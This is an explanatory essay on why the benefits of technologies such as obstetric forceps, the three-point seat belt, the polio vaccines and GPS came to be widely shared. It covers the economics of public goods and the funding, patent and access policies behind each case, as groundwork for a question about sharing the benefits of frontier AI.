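# Why some technologies' benefits were widely shared, and whether the same arrangements could work for frontier AI

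## What does it mean for a technology's benefits to be widely shared?

A technology's benefits are widely shared when most people who could gain from it do, including those who could never have paid their share of its development cost. Few inventions reach that point quickly. The polio vaccine, GPS (the United States' satellite navigation system), the crops of CGIAR (a network of publicly funded agricultural research centres) and the internet's protocols came close by different routes, and their histories follow. They differ from inventions that stayed with a few owners partly because of cost and partly because of choice. Two much smaller life-saving devices show the role of choice most clearly.

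Obstetric forceps are a pair of blades that close around a baby's head so that an attendant can pull the baby out when labour stalls. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed them in the early 1600s, when a doctor facing an obstructed birth could do little except try a caesarean section, which often killed the mother, or break her pubic bone. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) recounts that the family kept the instrument to itself for more than three generations. According to stories repeated in the Dittrick Medical History Center's *Secrets! The curious history of the Chamberlen forceps*, they blindfolded patients, sent everyone else out of the room, and used noisemakers to thwart eavesdroppers at the door. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device, and within a decade forceps were part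 of standard practice, first in Europe and then more widely.

The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret, but they would have revealed them for money. According to Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 hoping to sell the secret, but he failed to deliver a patient of the French obstetrician François Mauriceau and fatally ruptured her uterus. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, prints a letter about the instruments and a petition to the House of Commons that were later found behind a trapdoor in the family's old house in Essex. The petition lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that the secret would be revealed in return for a grant of money.

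Volvo let every other car maker use its patent on the three-point seat belt without paying, an arrangement called a royalty-free licence. Nils Bohlin, an engineer whom Volvo hired in 1958, spent about a year on the belt. It had one strap across the chest and one across the hips, both meeting at a low point beside the seat, and a driver could fasten it with one hand. Volvo fitted it from 1959. Volvo's website says the company shared the patent immediately, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* puts the decision around 1963, when all Volvos had front belts. Volvo probably gave up less than the popular story suggests, because a Y-shaped three-point belt already existed and, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, Bohlin was not certain to get his patent. Other makers took up the design quickly, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates of 250,000 to 350,000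 lives saved in the United States alone.

### Who pays for something that anyone can copy

Economists describe these cases by whether a good is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. A pair of forceps and a dose of vaccine are rival, but the forceps' design and the vaccine's formula are not. Dalrymple (2003), in *Scientific Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, traces the idea that knowledge is non-rival to St Augustine, around the year 400, and then to an 1813 letter in which Thomas Jefferson compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which does not dim the first. A good is excludable if its owner can keep non-payers out by law, secrecy or technical control. The Chamberlens used secrecy, and Volvo's patent gave it the legal power to exclude others. Economists call a good that is neither rival nor excludable a public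 good, a term whose modern use goes back to two articles by Paul Samuelson in the 1950s.

Non-exclusion is a deliberate choice to let anyone use a technology without permission or a fee. An owner can make this choice, as Volvo did, even when the technology is excludable, meaning that it would be quite easy to stop others from using it.

Free knowledge is seldom enough by itself. Dalrymple points out that knowledge is cheap to share but can be expensive to produce, and that it does people little good until somebody turns it into a product or a process. Users then need complements, the other things a technology requires, such as a trained midwife, a clinic, electricity, or a car in which to install a seat belt.

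The awkward part is the cost of producing the knowledge in the first place. Call the one-off cost of creating a technology its fixed cost, F, and the cost of serving one more user its marginal cost, c. With n users, the average cost of serving each of them is

average cost = F/n + c

A hypothetical vaccine costs $1 billion to develop and $2 a dose to make. With 10 million users the average cost is $102, with 100 million it is $12, and with a billion it is $3. The development cost per user shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows, but it never disappears, so a price equal to the $2 marginal cost never repays the development cost. Suppose a billion people need one dose each. A hundred million of them would pay up to $20, and the other 900 million could pay no more than $2.50.

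| Arrangement | Price | People served | Seller's balance after the $1 billion fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost price | $2 | 1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Highest price that everyone can pay | $2.50 | 1 billion | −$500 million |
| Lowest single price that breaks even | $12 | 100 million | 0 |
| Monopoly price | $20 | 100 million | +$800 million |
| Public pays F, doses sell at marginal cost | $2 | 1 billion | 0 |
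| Cross-subsidy | $12 and $2 | 1 billion | 0 |

No single price both covers the full cost and reaches everybody. At either $12 or $20, 900 million people go without a dose, though they would pay more than a dose costs to make. Measuring that loss in money understates it, because what a poor family can pay for a vaccine is weak evidence of what the vaccine is worth to them.

There are three ways to solve this problem, and each has a weakness. One is public payment, in which taxpayers cover the fixed cost, here a dollar per person served, and the price can fall to $2 or to nothing. But someone has to decide which projects to fund, and taxpayers in one country may see no reason to pay for users in another. The government can also pay after the invention is made by buying the rights, which is roughly what the Chamberlen petition proposed. Adam Smith described the general case in 1776, when he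 wrote that the sovereign has a duty to maintain works that benefit a whole society but could never repay the individuals who built them.

A temporary monopoly, the idea behind patents, requires no public money. The inventor charges $20 for a fixed term, after which competitors copy the product and push the price down towards $2. Nobody has to choose in advance which inventions to reward, because buyers do that through their purchases. But the 900 million have to wait for the price to fall, and if the product is a vaccine, some of them die in the meantime.

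Cross-subsidy serves everyone at once by charging richer buyers more. If the better-off pay $12 and the rest pay $2, the seller covers its costs. This works only while the seller can tell the two groups apart and keep the $2 doses from being resold to the better-off, so it too depends on exclusion. In a looser form, sales of one product pay for another. Volvo made its money from cars, and developing the seat belt took about a year of one engineer's work plus a run of crash tests, so giving the design away cost it little. The Chamberlens had no other product to pay for sharing their forceps.

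### Access, use and money

"Widely shared" can mean that many people are able to use a technology, that they use it a lot, or that the money it makes is not concentrated among its owners. A technology can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) provides the best long-run evidence on access and use. It follows 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanised spindles of 1779 to the internet. For each technology, Comin and Mestieri fitted a curve of how its use grows over time, allowing for national income, and assumed that the curve has the same shape in every country. Two countries' curves can then differ in two ways. A curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later, and that distance is the adoption lag. It lies lower if people use the technology less even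 long after it arrives, and that distance is the gap in intensity of use. The curve also lets Comin and Mestieri estimate when a technology arrived without observing the year. Use climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently.

The average adoption lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. Lags were shorter for newer technologies everywhere, falling by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention outside the West and about 0.8 percent in Western countries. Access has therefore converged, but intensity of use has diverged. The average country's intensity of use was 47 percent of the Western level, and outside the West the relative level fell by about half a percent for each later year of invention. On that trend, a technology invented a century later would have a relative intensity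 about 40 percent lower. *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (Comin 2016), a plainer summary of the same research, reports that the internet's penetration in the median non-Western country is about a third of the Western level, although it arrived within a few years.

These estimates come from a model and depend heavily on its assumption of a common shape. When Comin and Mestieri dropped that assumption as a check, they found slightly stronger divergence. They also discarded about a third of their country-technology pairs because the estimated lag was implausible or too imprecise. Still, the estimated effect is large. Average income in the West rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and the differences in diffusion reproduce about three quarters of that widening. Late arrival of technologies explains much of the widening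 in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth.

It is less clear why use stays low. The intensity measure combines everything that holds a technology back in a country, from taxes to missing roads to lack of credit, and the model cannot separate these causes. Comin conjectures that firms gain the know-how to exploit a new machine by using its predecessor, so early adopters keep pulling ahead. If this is even partly right, free access removes only one obstacle, and much of the remaining difference in use depends on complements such as know-how.

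The third measure, who keeps the money, looks more encouraging at first. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States' non-farm business sector have kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators initially capture around 7 percent of the value an innovation adds, and that share shrinks as competitors catch up. A revised version of the study, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), also estimated profits for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the gains.

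Nordhaus compared this with the stock market of the late 1990s. Suppose productivity growth in the "new economy", taken as 5 percent of output, had jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year. To justify the roughly $6 trillion that investors added to the value of its firms between 1995 and 2000, their owners would have had to keep 90 percent of the surplus, some forty times the historical share.

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the benefits is an average for one rich country, and some owners keep far more. More importantly, the other 98 percent goes to people who use the technology, largely through lower prices and better products, so few people benefit where few use it or where they use it little. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that the benefits of innovation spread automatically. Nor does it show that inventors need no protection, because Nordhaus measured an economy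 that already had patents.

### Whether everyone is entitled to a share

None of this settles whether people are owed a share of the benefits. Gabriel, who works at the AI company Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue in their Central Claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, meaning those that would transform many parts of life and could create enormous value. To benefit materially, people need more than formal access. They must be in a position to enjoy the goods or services, which in Comin and Mestieri's terms is closer to use than to arrival.

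Five arguments support sharing a technology's benefits widely. First, people have human rights to basic necessities, and some technologies are the only way, or the best feasible way, to provide them. This argument no longer applies once basic needs are met. Second, anyone who can do great good at comparatively little sacrifice ought to do it. Third, nobody chooses their place of birth, yet it has an extreme effect on life chances. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country. Fourth, every invention depends on knowledge that humanity built together and on the present work of teachers, miners and taxpayers, who deserve a return. Fifth, the rules of the world economy bind people who had no say in them and leave many hungry, so those who benefit from the system share a duty to repair it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede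 that none of the five is decisive alone, and they rest the case on the overlap between them.

One objection to sharing benefits widely is that inventors have rights too. They bear the cost and the risk, and fewer people will invent if others may take the results. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. The article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that gives everyone a share in scientific advancement also protects the material interests of authors, and people who contribute more may be owed more. But they reject a right to exclusive benefit. Such a right would oblige everyone else not to use an invention without permission, and it is hard to explain how one person's act could create that duty, especially when many others contributed or have urgent claims of their own. They also argue that institutions can reward inventors and still spread the gains, though they don't specify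 which institutions should do this.

That reply is effective against an owner who wants to keep everything, as the Chamberlens did. It helps much less in deciding how large the inventor's share should be or how long a patent may exclude others. In the vaccine example, public payment and cross-subsidy satisfy both sides, while a patent at $20 satisfies the inventor now and the other 900 million people only years later. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary markets can meet the claim where prices do not unduly limit use, so much depends on what counts as an undue limit.

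They intend the claim to cover advanced artificial intelligence, provided that it proves as transformative and beneficial as they expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI. In practice, the term refers to the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the chips and computing time that developers need to train or run such models. Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. API access is use of a model through its owner's servers, on terms that the owner can change. Releasing the weights is a form of non-exclusion, whereas a company that offers only API access can still exclude people, even if it charges nothing.

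## How did the polio vaccine reach most of the world's children?

Poliovirus lives in the gut and spreads through human sewage. Most people who catch it have mild symptoms or none, but in a minority it attacks the nerves and leaves muscles weak or paralysed for life. Paralysis became more common as countries grew cleaner. The Science History Institute explains that antibodies from their mothers protected babies who were exposed to the virus in their first months. As hygiene improved, more children were first exposed after they had lost that protection. In the last years before a vaccine, polio paralysed between 13,000 and 20,000 American children a year, according to SBS's *Jonas Salk*, a Washington Post article by Brian Palmer.

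Two vaccines ended the polio epidemics. Jonas Salk, a virologist at the University of Pittsburgh, killed the virus with formaldehyde and injected it. Albert Sabin, at the University of Cincinnati, used a weakened live virus that people could swallow. American donors paid for Salk's vaccine, and American children got it first. Sabin's vaccine was the main one used in the rest of the world.

### Small donations and a $9 million bet

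The United States government did almost no research on polio, so a private charity took on the work (Michigan Public, 2020). President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had disabled at 39, announced the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1937, and his former law partner Basil O'Connor ran it. *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity* (Brandt, 1978) describes how the foundation broke with older philanthropy by asking everybody for money, not just the rich. In January 1938, a radio appeal for dimes (ten-cent coins) brought more than 2.6 million of them to the White House mail room. The foundation's annual budget grew from $3 million to $50 million in the 13 years before Salk's vaccine came out. In the year of its release, 80 million people gave, many of them only a few cents.

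The foundation spent its research money on long-term grants to established scientists. With its support, John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins showed in 1949 that poliovirus would grow in laboratory cultures of non-nerve tissue, which let researchers produce the virus in quantity. From 1951 the foundation gave Salk $200,000 a year for three years, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. It also paid for Sabin's work on a rival live vaccine. But in 1953 a handful of people at the charity committed it to a national trial of Salk's vaccine, giving up any serious prospect of testing a live one soon, and Sabin became the trial's leading critic.

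Scientists argued over how to run the trial. The foundation first planned to vaccinate volunteers and compare them with unvaccinated children. Its Vaccine Advisory Committee objected that families who volunteered differed in wealth from those who did not, and wealth affected a child's risk of paralysis. The committee wanted a double-blind test, in which half the volunteers would get the vaccine, half would get salt water, and neither the families nor the doctors would know which. Salk was appalled, and wrote to O'Connor that he would feel responsible for every child who received a placebo and became paralysed.

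The foundation used both designs. The trial began on 26 April 1954 and enrolled more than 1.8 million children in 45 states. In 84 areas, over 400,000 children had three injections, and about half of them received salt water instead of vaccine. In another 127 areas, doctors vaccinated some children and only observed others. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan evaluated the results, after insisting that the foundation not supervise him or set a timetable. On 12 April 1955 he announced that the vaccine was 80 to 90 percent effective in the placebo areas and slightly less effective in the observed areas.

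Meanwhile, manufacturers could not sell vaccine without a licence, and no licence could come before Francis reported. Making vaccine on a large scale took months, so if they waited for his report, there would be too little for the 1955 polio season. So in 1954 O'Connor ordered 25 million cubic centimetres for $9 million, which Time called a gamble. The order was riskier than what economists now call an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product at a set price once it exists and works. If the trial had failed, the foundation would have owned $9 million of useless vaccine. Brandt points out that Congress could have taken on this risk but did not.

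### Why nobody patented it

On the evening of Francis's announcement, the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked Salk on television who owned the patent. "Well, the people, I would say," Salk replied. "There is no patent. Could you patent the sun?" Campaigners against high drug prices have quoted him ever since, usually as proof that he gave up a fortune.

Salk probably didn't give up a fortune by not patenting the vaccine. The Los Angeles Times' *On Jonas Salk's 100th birthday, a celebration of his polio vaccine*, which draws on David Oshinsky's history of polio, reports that the foundation and the University of Pittsburgh had both looked into a patent. Salk told them his techniques were not new and built on years of other people's work. Their patent attorney concluded that anything patentable would be narrow and "of doubtful value". Jane Smith, who wrote a book about the vaccine, found the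 foundation's legal inquiry in its archives.

The foundation's reason for wanting a patent is less certain. Palmer thinks the lawyers probably meant only to stop companies from making unlicensed, low-quality vaccine, and finds no sign that the foundation hoped to profit. Oshinsky also writes that the foundation wanted control over quality, though Sabin complained at the time that it behaved like a commercial company with a patent to protect.

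The moral explanation is partly right. Before it decided against a patent, the foundation had already promised to give several drug companies the formula and the production process for free. Its staff agreed almost unanimously that the public had paid for the vaccine once and should not pay again through a patent. The foundation, rather than Salk, chose not to exclude others, and it could afford to because donors had already covered the fixed cost. As Robert Cook-Deegan of Duke University told Palmer, the foundation "didn't need an incentive structure". Late in life, Salk helped start a company to develop an HIV vaccine, which did seek a patent.

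### The Cutter incident

With no patent to delay them, six firms got licences on the day of the announcement, and several million children were vaccinated within weeks. On 25 and 26 April, doctors in Chicago and California reported polio in children who had just received vaccine from one of the six, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley. Cutter recalled its vaccine at once at the request of the government, which had no legal power to order a recall.

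The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) presents strong evidence that live virus in Cutter's vaccine caused polio. Among about 409,000 people who received it, 69 developed polio within a month, or 17 per 100,000, and 59 of them were paralysed. Among nearly five million people who received other firms' vaccine, the rate was below 1 per 100,000. In 43 of the 55 Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb. The final toll was larger, but sources disagree on it. Brandt gives 260 cases and 11 deaths, while *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives 220,000 infections, 164 people paralysed and 10 deaths.

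Formaldehyde kills poliovirus gradually, and manufacturers sometimes found live virus after the process should have finished. Everyone had assumed that treating the virus for long enough left a wide margin of safety. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book, lists the firms' poor understanding of this step among several causes of the incident.

The government had also relaxed its checks when the vaccine was licensed. During the trial, every batch had to pass tests in three laboratories (the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's), and a firm had to make eleven safe lots in a row before anyone used its vaccine. After that, the law required only written records from the manufacturer. The government ran its own tissue-culture tests on about half the lots and monkey tests on six. Cutter had thrown away 9 of its 27 lots because they contained live virus, but its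 records covered only the lots it wanted to sell, and no rule required it to report the others.

On 7 May the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, suspended vaccination nationwide. The service then rewrote its safety requirements, made them compulsory and stepped up factory inspections. It replaced its 35-person vaccine office with a Division of Biologics Standards four times the size.

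The foundation had wanted a patent so that it could police quality, but I doubt that a patent alone would have done much to prevent the disaster. The foundation had chosen Cutter itself, and a patent would have helped only if the foundation had written the trial's strict tests into its licences. Even when a design is given to everyone, someone still has to check what they make from it.

### Getting the vaccine to American children

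The foundation supplied free vaccine for first- and second-grade schoolchildren. Everyone else depended on a supply that the Cutter investigation had delayed. Roos describes shortages in the United States while Canada had plenty. The Public Health Service drew up a voluntary plan that would divide the vaccine among the states in proportion to their number of children in the priority age group. Each state then decided how much to send to public clinics and how much to drugstores and private doctors.

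That plan shared out the doses fairly between states but did not pay for them. In August 1955 Congress passed the Poliomyelitis Vaccination Assistance Act, which gave states money to buy vaccine. Deaths from polio fell by half within a year, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Jonas Salk and polio vaccine*. But uptake was uneven. Children needed several injections, and families who relied on private doctors had to pay for the visits. In the later 1950s polio became concentrated in poor city neighbourhoods, many of them Black, where fewer children had received all their injections. Chicago had an outbreak of this kind in 1956.

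### Sabin's vaccine and the wait in poor countries

Salk's vaccine was a poor fit for countries with few clinics because somebody with a clean needle has to inject it. Its killed virus does not multiply in the body, so each dose must contain a lot of it, and manufacturers have to grow large quantities of dangerous virus under strict containment. Sabin's live virus multiplies in the gut, so a small amount is enough, and a volunteer with an hour's training can put drops on a child's tongue or on a sugar cube. Sabin's vaccine also does more to stop the disease from spreading, because a child injected with Salk's is protected from paralysis but can still grow the virus in the gut and pass it to others.

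Sabin could not get backing for a large American trial because Salk's vaccine was already in use. In 1957, during the Cold War, he persuaded the Soviet Union's health ministry to run one instead. The Soviet trials began with 20,000 children, according to *Fool's-gold science*, and became very large. The United States approved the oral vaccine in 1961, and the World Health Organization (WHO) began using doses from Soviet factories.

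To make live vaccine, a manufacturer needs the right virus to start from as well as a written formula. Because the virus copies itself, Sabin could share his master strains without running out. He gave a set to the drug company Pfizer, which worked out large-scale production in Britain, and in 1972 he gave the strains to WHO, which could pass them to producers elsewhere.

By the early 1960s the world had a cheap vaccine that was easy to deliver, and no owner was withholding it. Most poor children still went without it for at least another twenty years. WHO and the UN children's agency UNICEF estimate that only about a fifth of the world's infants received three doses in 1980. The share reached about three quarters by 1990 and was 84 percent in 2024. In the early 1990s Pakistan alone still had an estimated 20,000 cases a year, according to Outbreak News Today's *Afghanistan reports 4 more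 wild poliovirus* (2026). Polio paralysed that many children in the United States in its worst years before Salk's vaccine.

The vaccine was slow to reach poor countries partly because doctors long believed that polio paralysed few children there, since most were infected as babies. Surveys of lameness among schoolchildren in the 1970s showed that it paralysed many. The larger obstacle was that many countries had no system for reaching every infant several times, and no equivalent of the March of Dimes to pay for one. American donors had paid to develop the vaccine, but they gave their money to protect American children.

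### The eradication campaign

Latin American governments held repeated mass campaigns in which health workers and volunteers gave the oral vaccine to huge numbers of children within days. This meant they could vaccinate children without waiting until every area had a clinic. In 1994 WHO declared the Western Hemisphere free of naturally occurring polio.

In 1988, when polio was endemic in 125 countries and caused an estimated 350,000 cases a year, WHO's member states resolved to eradicate it. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) brought together WHO, UNICEF, the United States' Centers for Disease Control and the service club Rotary International, while governments did most of the fieldwork. The initiative supplied money for doses year after year, laboratories to test samples from paralysed children and from sewage, and people to go door to door, none of which the vaccine's inventors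 could provide.

Some of that work consists of persuading families and finding children. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes a household head in Bauchi State, northern Nigeria, who refused the vaccine. He believed that illness came and went by God's will, and he suspected that the foreign vaccine was a plot to shrink the local population. Campaigners asked a respected Islamic leader from a nearby community to talk to the family instead of arguing with the man themselves, and after several days he agreed. In Ethiopia, volunteers map grazing areas and water points to find herders' children.

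The table gives wild-virus cases, mostly from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026). The 1988 figure is an estimate, and the later ones are confirmed cases.

| Year | Cases of wild polio |
|---|---|
| 1988 | about 350,000 |
| 2018 | 33 |
| 2019 | 176 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | 52 |
| 2026, to 1 December | at least 61 |

Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 50 reported cases in 2026 by 6 November (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026), up from 21 in all of 2025, and Pakistan had 11 by 1 December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Afghan health authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), while the virus in Pakistan's Khyber district has genetic links to Afghanistan. The virus may be spreading both ways, since families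 cross the border in both directions. The world will almost certainly miss its target of stopping wild transmission in 2026, which WHO set out in January (*Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

The oral vaccine has also become a source of polio. The weakened virus leaves the body in faeces, and where many children are unvaccinated it can spread among them for months and slowly regain the ability to paralyse. Researchers worried about this from the start, though *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, an account of the 1954 trial, concluded in 1972 that the strains were safe. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) recorded 88 vaccine-derived cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic by 7 October, compared with 40 wild cases worldwide. Rich countries can avoid the risk by paying for injections of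 killed vaccine, and a federal panel recommended in 1999 that the United States return to them. Poorer countries have relied on the oral vaccine for longer, so they bear more of the danger when vaccination rates fall.

Stopping both kinds of outbreak takes steady funding, but funding is shrinking. Before a pledging event in December 2025, GPEI faced a 30 percent budget cut for 2026 and a $1.7 billion gap through 2029, according to the aggregator Particle News' *Funding squeeze tests late stage polio fight*. *World Polio Day* (Levin 2026), written for the British Polio Fellowship, reports that Britain has since decided to end its direct funding, even as falling vaccination rates and more frequent detection of the virus in sewers raise the risk of an outbreak. Health workers still vaccinated more than 168 million children in 22 countries in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Sentinel's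 *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). As funding falls, governments must decide which of the campaign's laboratories, surveillance networks and local health workers to pay for themselves.

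## Why can anyone use GPS without paying?

The United States' Global Positioning System (GPS) costs no more to run when another person uses it, because its roughly 30 satellites only broadcast. The polio campaign, by contrast, has to find money for every dose. American officials still had to decide to let the public use GPS, and for most of the 1990s they deliberately gave civilians a less accurate signal than the armed forces got.

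### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts its position and the time at which it sent the message. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a receiver can work out its distance from the satellite if it knows how long the signal took. The difficulty is that the receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite i it has the equation

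√((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) = v × (Tᵢ − tᵢ − b)

Here (x, y, z) is the receiver's position and (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's. The signal left at time tᵢ and arrived at time Tᵢ by the receiver's clock, b is how far ahead that clock is, and v is the speed of light. There are four unknowns (x, y, z and b), so signals from four satellites are enough. The solution also gives the receiver accurate time, which phone networks and power grids use to synchronize their equipment.

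GPS receivers pick up signals but send none, so the operator can't tell who is using the system, which makes it hard to charge them. This design suited the armed forces, because a soldier who transmits can reveal his position. Geostar, a private venture, planned to use two-way radio between receiver and satellite, which would have let its operator identify users and charge them. Serving another GPS user also costs nothing, leaving aside any military effect, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research organisation RAND for the White House. A state-run AI service would differ, because every answer uses computing time.

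No company had a commercial reason to pay the fixed cost of GPS, which was more than $10 billion over two decades, so the military paid, though it almost didn't. In 1979 the Pentagon cut about 30 percent from the programme's budget for the first half of the 1980s. From 1980 to 1982 the programme's funding went to zero, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had to restore it. The Army, Navy and Air Force would all use GPS, but none wanted to pay for a system that also served the other two.

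### What the government could still withhold

Pace and colleagues point out that the government could have limited GPS, which some people call a public good, to paying users by encrypting the civilian signal and selling the keys. Planners considered this early in the programme. By 1995 it was no longer practical without costly changes to the whole system, because civilians already owned receivers that used the open signal.

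The military kept some control. The satellites sent a precise signal, which the military could encrypt, and a coarser one that anyone could read. From 1990 the Air Force deliberately made the coarser signal worse by adding small, changing errors to the satellites' timing, a practice known as selective availability. Civilian receivers were then accurate only to about 100 metres, while military ones were accurate to better than 10, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*.

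Selective availability is an early example of a government releasing a weaker public version of a sensitive technology, and it lost much of its effect within a few years. A ground station that knows its true location can compare it with the position GPS gives and broadcast the difference, which nearby receivers can use to correct their own positions. Companies sold these corrections, and the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, were building free services to remove the error that the Air Force was adding.

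Degrading the signal also caused problems for the armed forces. In the 1991 Gulf War they had too few military receivers, hastily ordered more than 10,000 commercial ones, and turned the degradation off so that their troops could use them. The Pentagon could not get a quick waiver of its purchasing rules, so the Japanese government bought many of the receivers and donated them.

Selective availability also did little to stop enemies from using GPS. Pace and colleagues calculated that GPS could make missiles such as the Scud 20 to 25 percent more accurate, too little to matter for such inaccurate weapons, and that the degraded signal gave most of this improvement. They worried more about cruise missiles. They advised the government to keep selective availability until the military had shown that it could block GPS in a particular region.

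### How civilian access became policy

Planners had civilians in mind for GPS from the start, as The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* documents. In the 1973 memo that set up the programme, the Pentagon asked its managers to consider civil users' needs, and a 1974 plan described a signal "in the clear to both the military and civil user". A popular story instead credits President Reagan with opening GPS to civilians in response to the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed 269 people. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered GPS to civilian aircraft once it became operational, which officials expected in 1988. The offer made an existing intention public when doing so had diplomatic value. In the same statement, the White House accused the Soviet Union of murder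 and called on it to help make flying safer.

The offer did not mention a price. In 1981 the Defense Department had given public notice that it was considering charging users worldwide, but it then decided against it. Pace and colleagues trace the reasons to a 1984 report to Congress. Officials wanted people to use GPS, and they expected fees to cost a lot to collect compared with the revenue. They also knew that charging would push customers towards private services such as Geostar or towards GLONASS, the Soviet equivalent.

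A modest fee on GPS receivers would have covered only a small part of the system's cost. Americans were expected to buy about 1.5 million receivers in 2000, so a $50 fee on each would have raised $75 million. That was less than the price of two satellites, and GPS cost around $400 million a year. Covering the full cost would have taken a fee of about $267 per receiver, when the price of mass-market receivers was heading below $200. A fee would also have helped foreign manufacturers and discouraged uses that nobody had thought of yet.

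Pace and colleagues argued that a free signal was also the best protection against rivals. By their rough calculation, a company that put $100 million into a competing service would need to earn at least $200 million a year from it, and few customers would pay for something they could get free. One satellite communications firm found that building its own source of exact time would delay the recovery of its investment by only about a year, but it chose GPS and kept the plan in reserve in case American policy changed. The danger was therefore that Washington would encourage rivals by charging for the signal, encrypting it or letting the satellites run down.

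The Los Angeles Times reported that users in Japan and Europe were reluctant to adopt GPS as their standard, and that GLONASS already offered everyone an undegraded signal. RAND wanted the White House to formally promise free civilian access, partly to protect an American GPS industry that it expected to reach $9 billion by the end of the decade. A separate study ordered by Congress went further. According to Lopez, it recommended that the Pentagon keep control of GPS but lose the power to degrade the civilian signal, because doing so added to foreign doubts about America's commitment.

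In March 1996, under President Clinton, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* committed the United States to providing civilian service worldwide "free of direct user fees" and announced the intention to end selective availability within a decade. Its goals included private investment in American GPS technology and acceptance of GPS abroad. The industry's trade council responded that foreign customers could now invest with confidence, FlightGlobal reported. Congress also put the commitment into a defence law, and the government repeated it to the international aviation and shipping organisations, according to the official *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. The legal protection is weak, however, because in the current law, the U.S. Code's *Promotion of United States Global Positioning System standards*, Congress only "encourages" the President to keep GPS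 free of direct fees.

The US government ended selective availability, its deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, at midnight on 1 May 2000, six years before the deadline. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) promised civilians up to ten times the accuracy, enough for an ambulance crew to know which side of a highway to go to. The Secretary of Defense had recommended the change. Threat assessments found that it would have minimal effect on national security, and the military had shown that it could deny GPS in a single region, as RAND had wanted, without degrading the signal for civilians worldwide.

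### What the free signal is worth

In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) at the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, paid for the study. For each of ten sectors, they counted only what GPS added beyond what people would have used without it, usually an improved version of Loran, an older network of radio beacons on the ground. They drew on interviews with nearly 200 specialists, surveys of professional surveyors and smartphone users, and industry statistics.

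| Sector | Main use of GPS | Benefit, 1984–2017 (billions of 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | Keeping wireless networks in step | 686 |
| Telematics | Routing and managing vehicle fleets | 325 |
| Location-based services | Smartphone maps and apps | 216 |
| Surveying | Faster, more accurate measurement | 48 |
| Oil and gas | Positioning for offshore drilling and exploration | 46 |
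| Electricity | Reliability and efficiency of the grid | 16 |
| Mining | Cheaper, more accurate operations | 12 |
| Agriculture | Guiding farm machinery | 6 |
| Maritime | Navigation and port operations | negligible |

Finance, the tenth sector, adds nothing to the total because other sources of exact time would have served it well enough.

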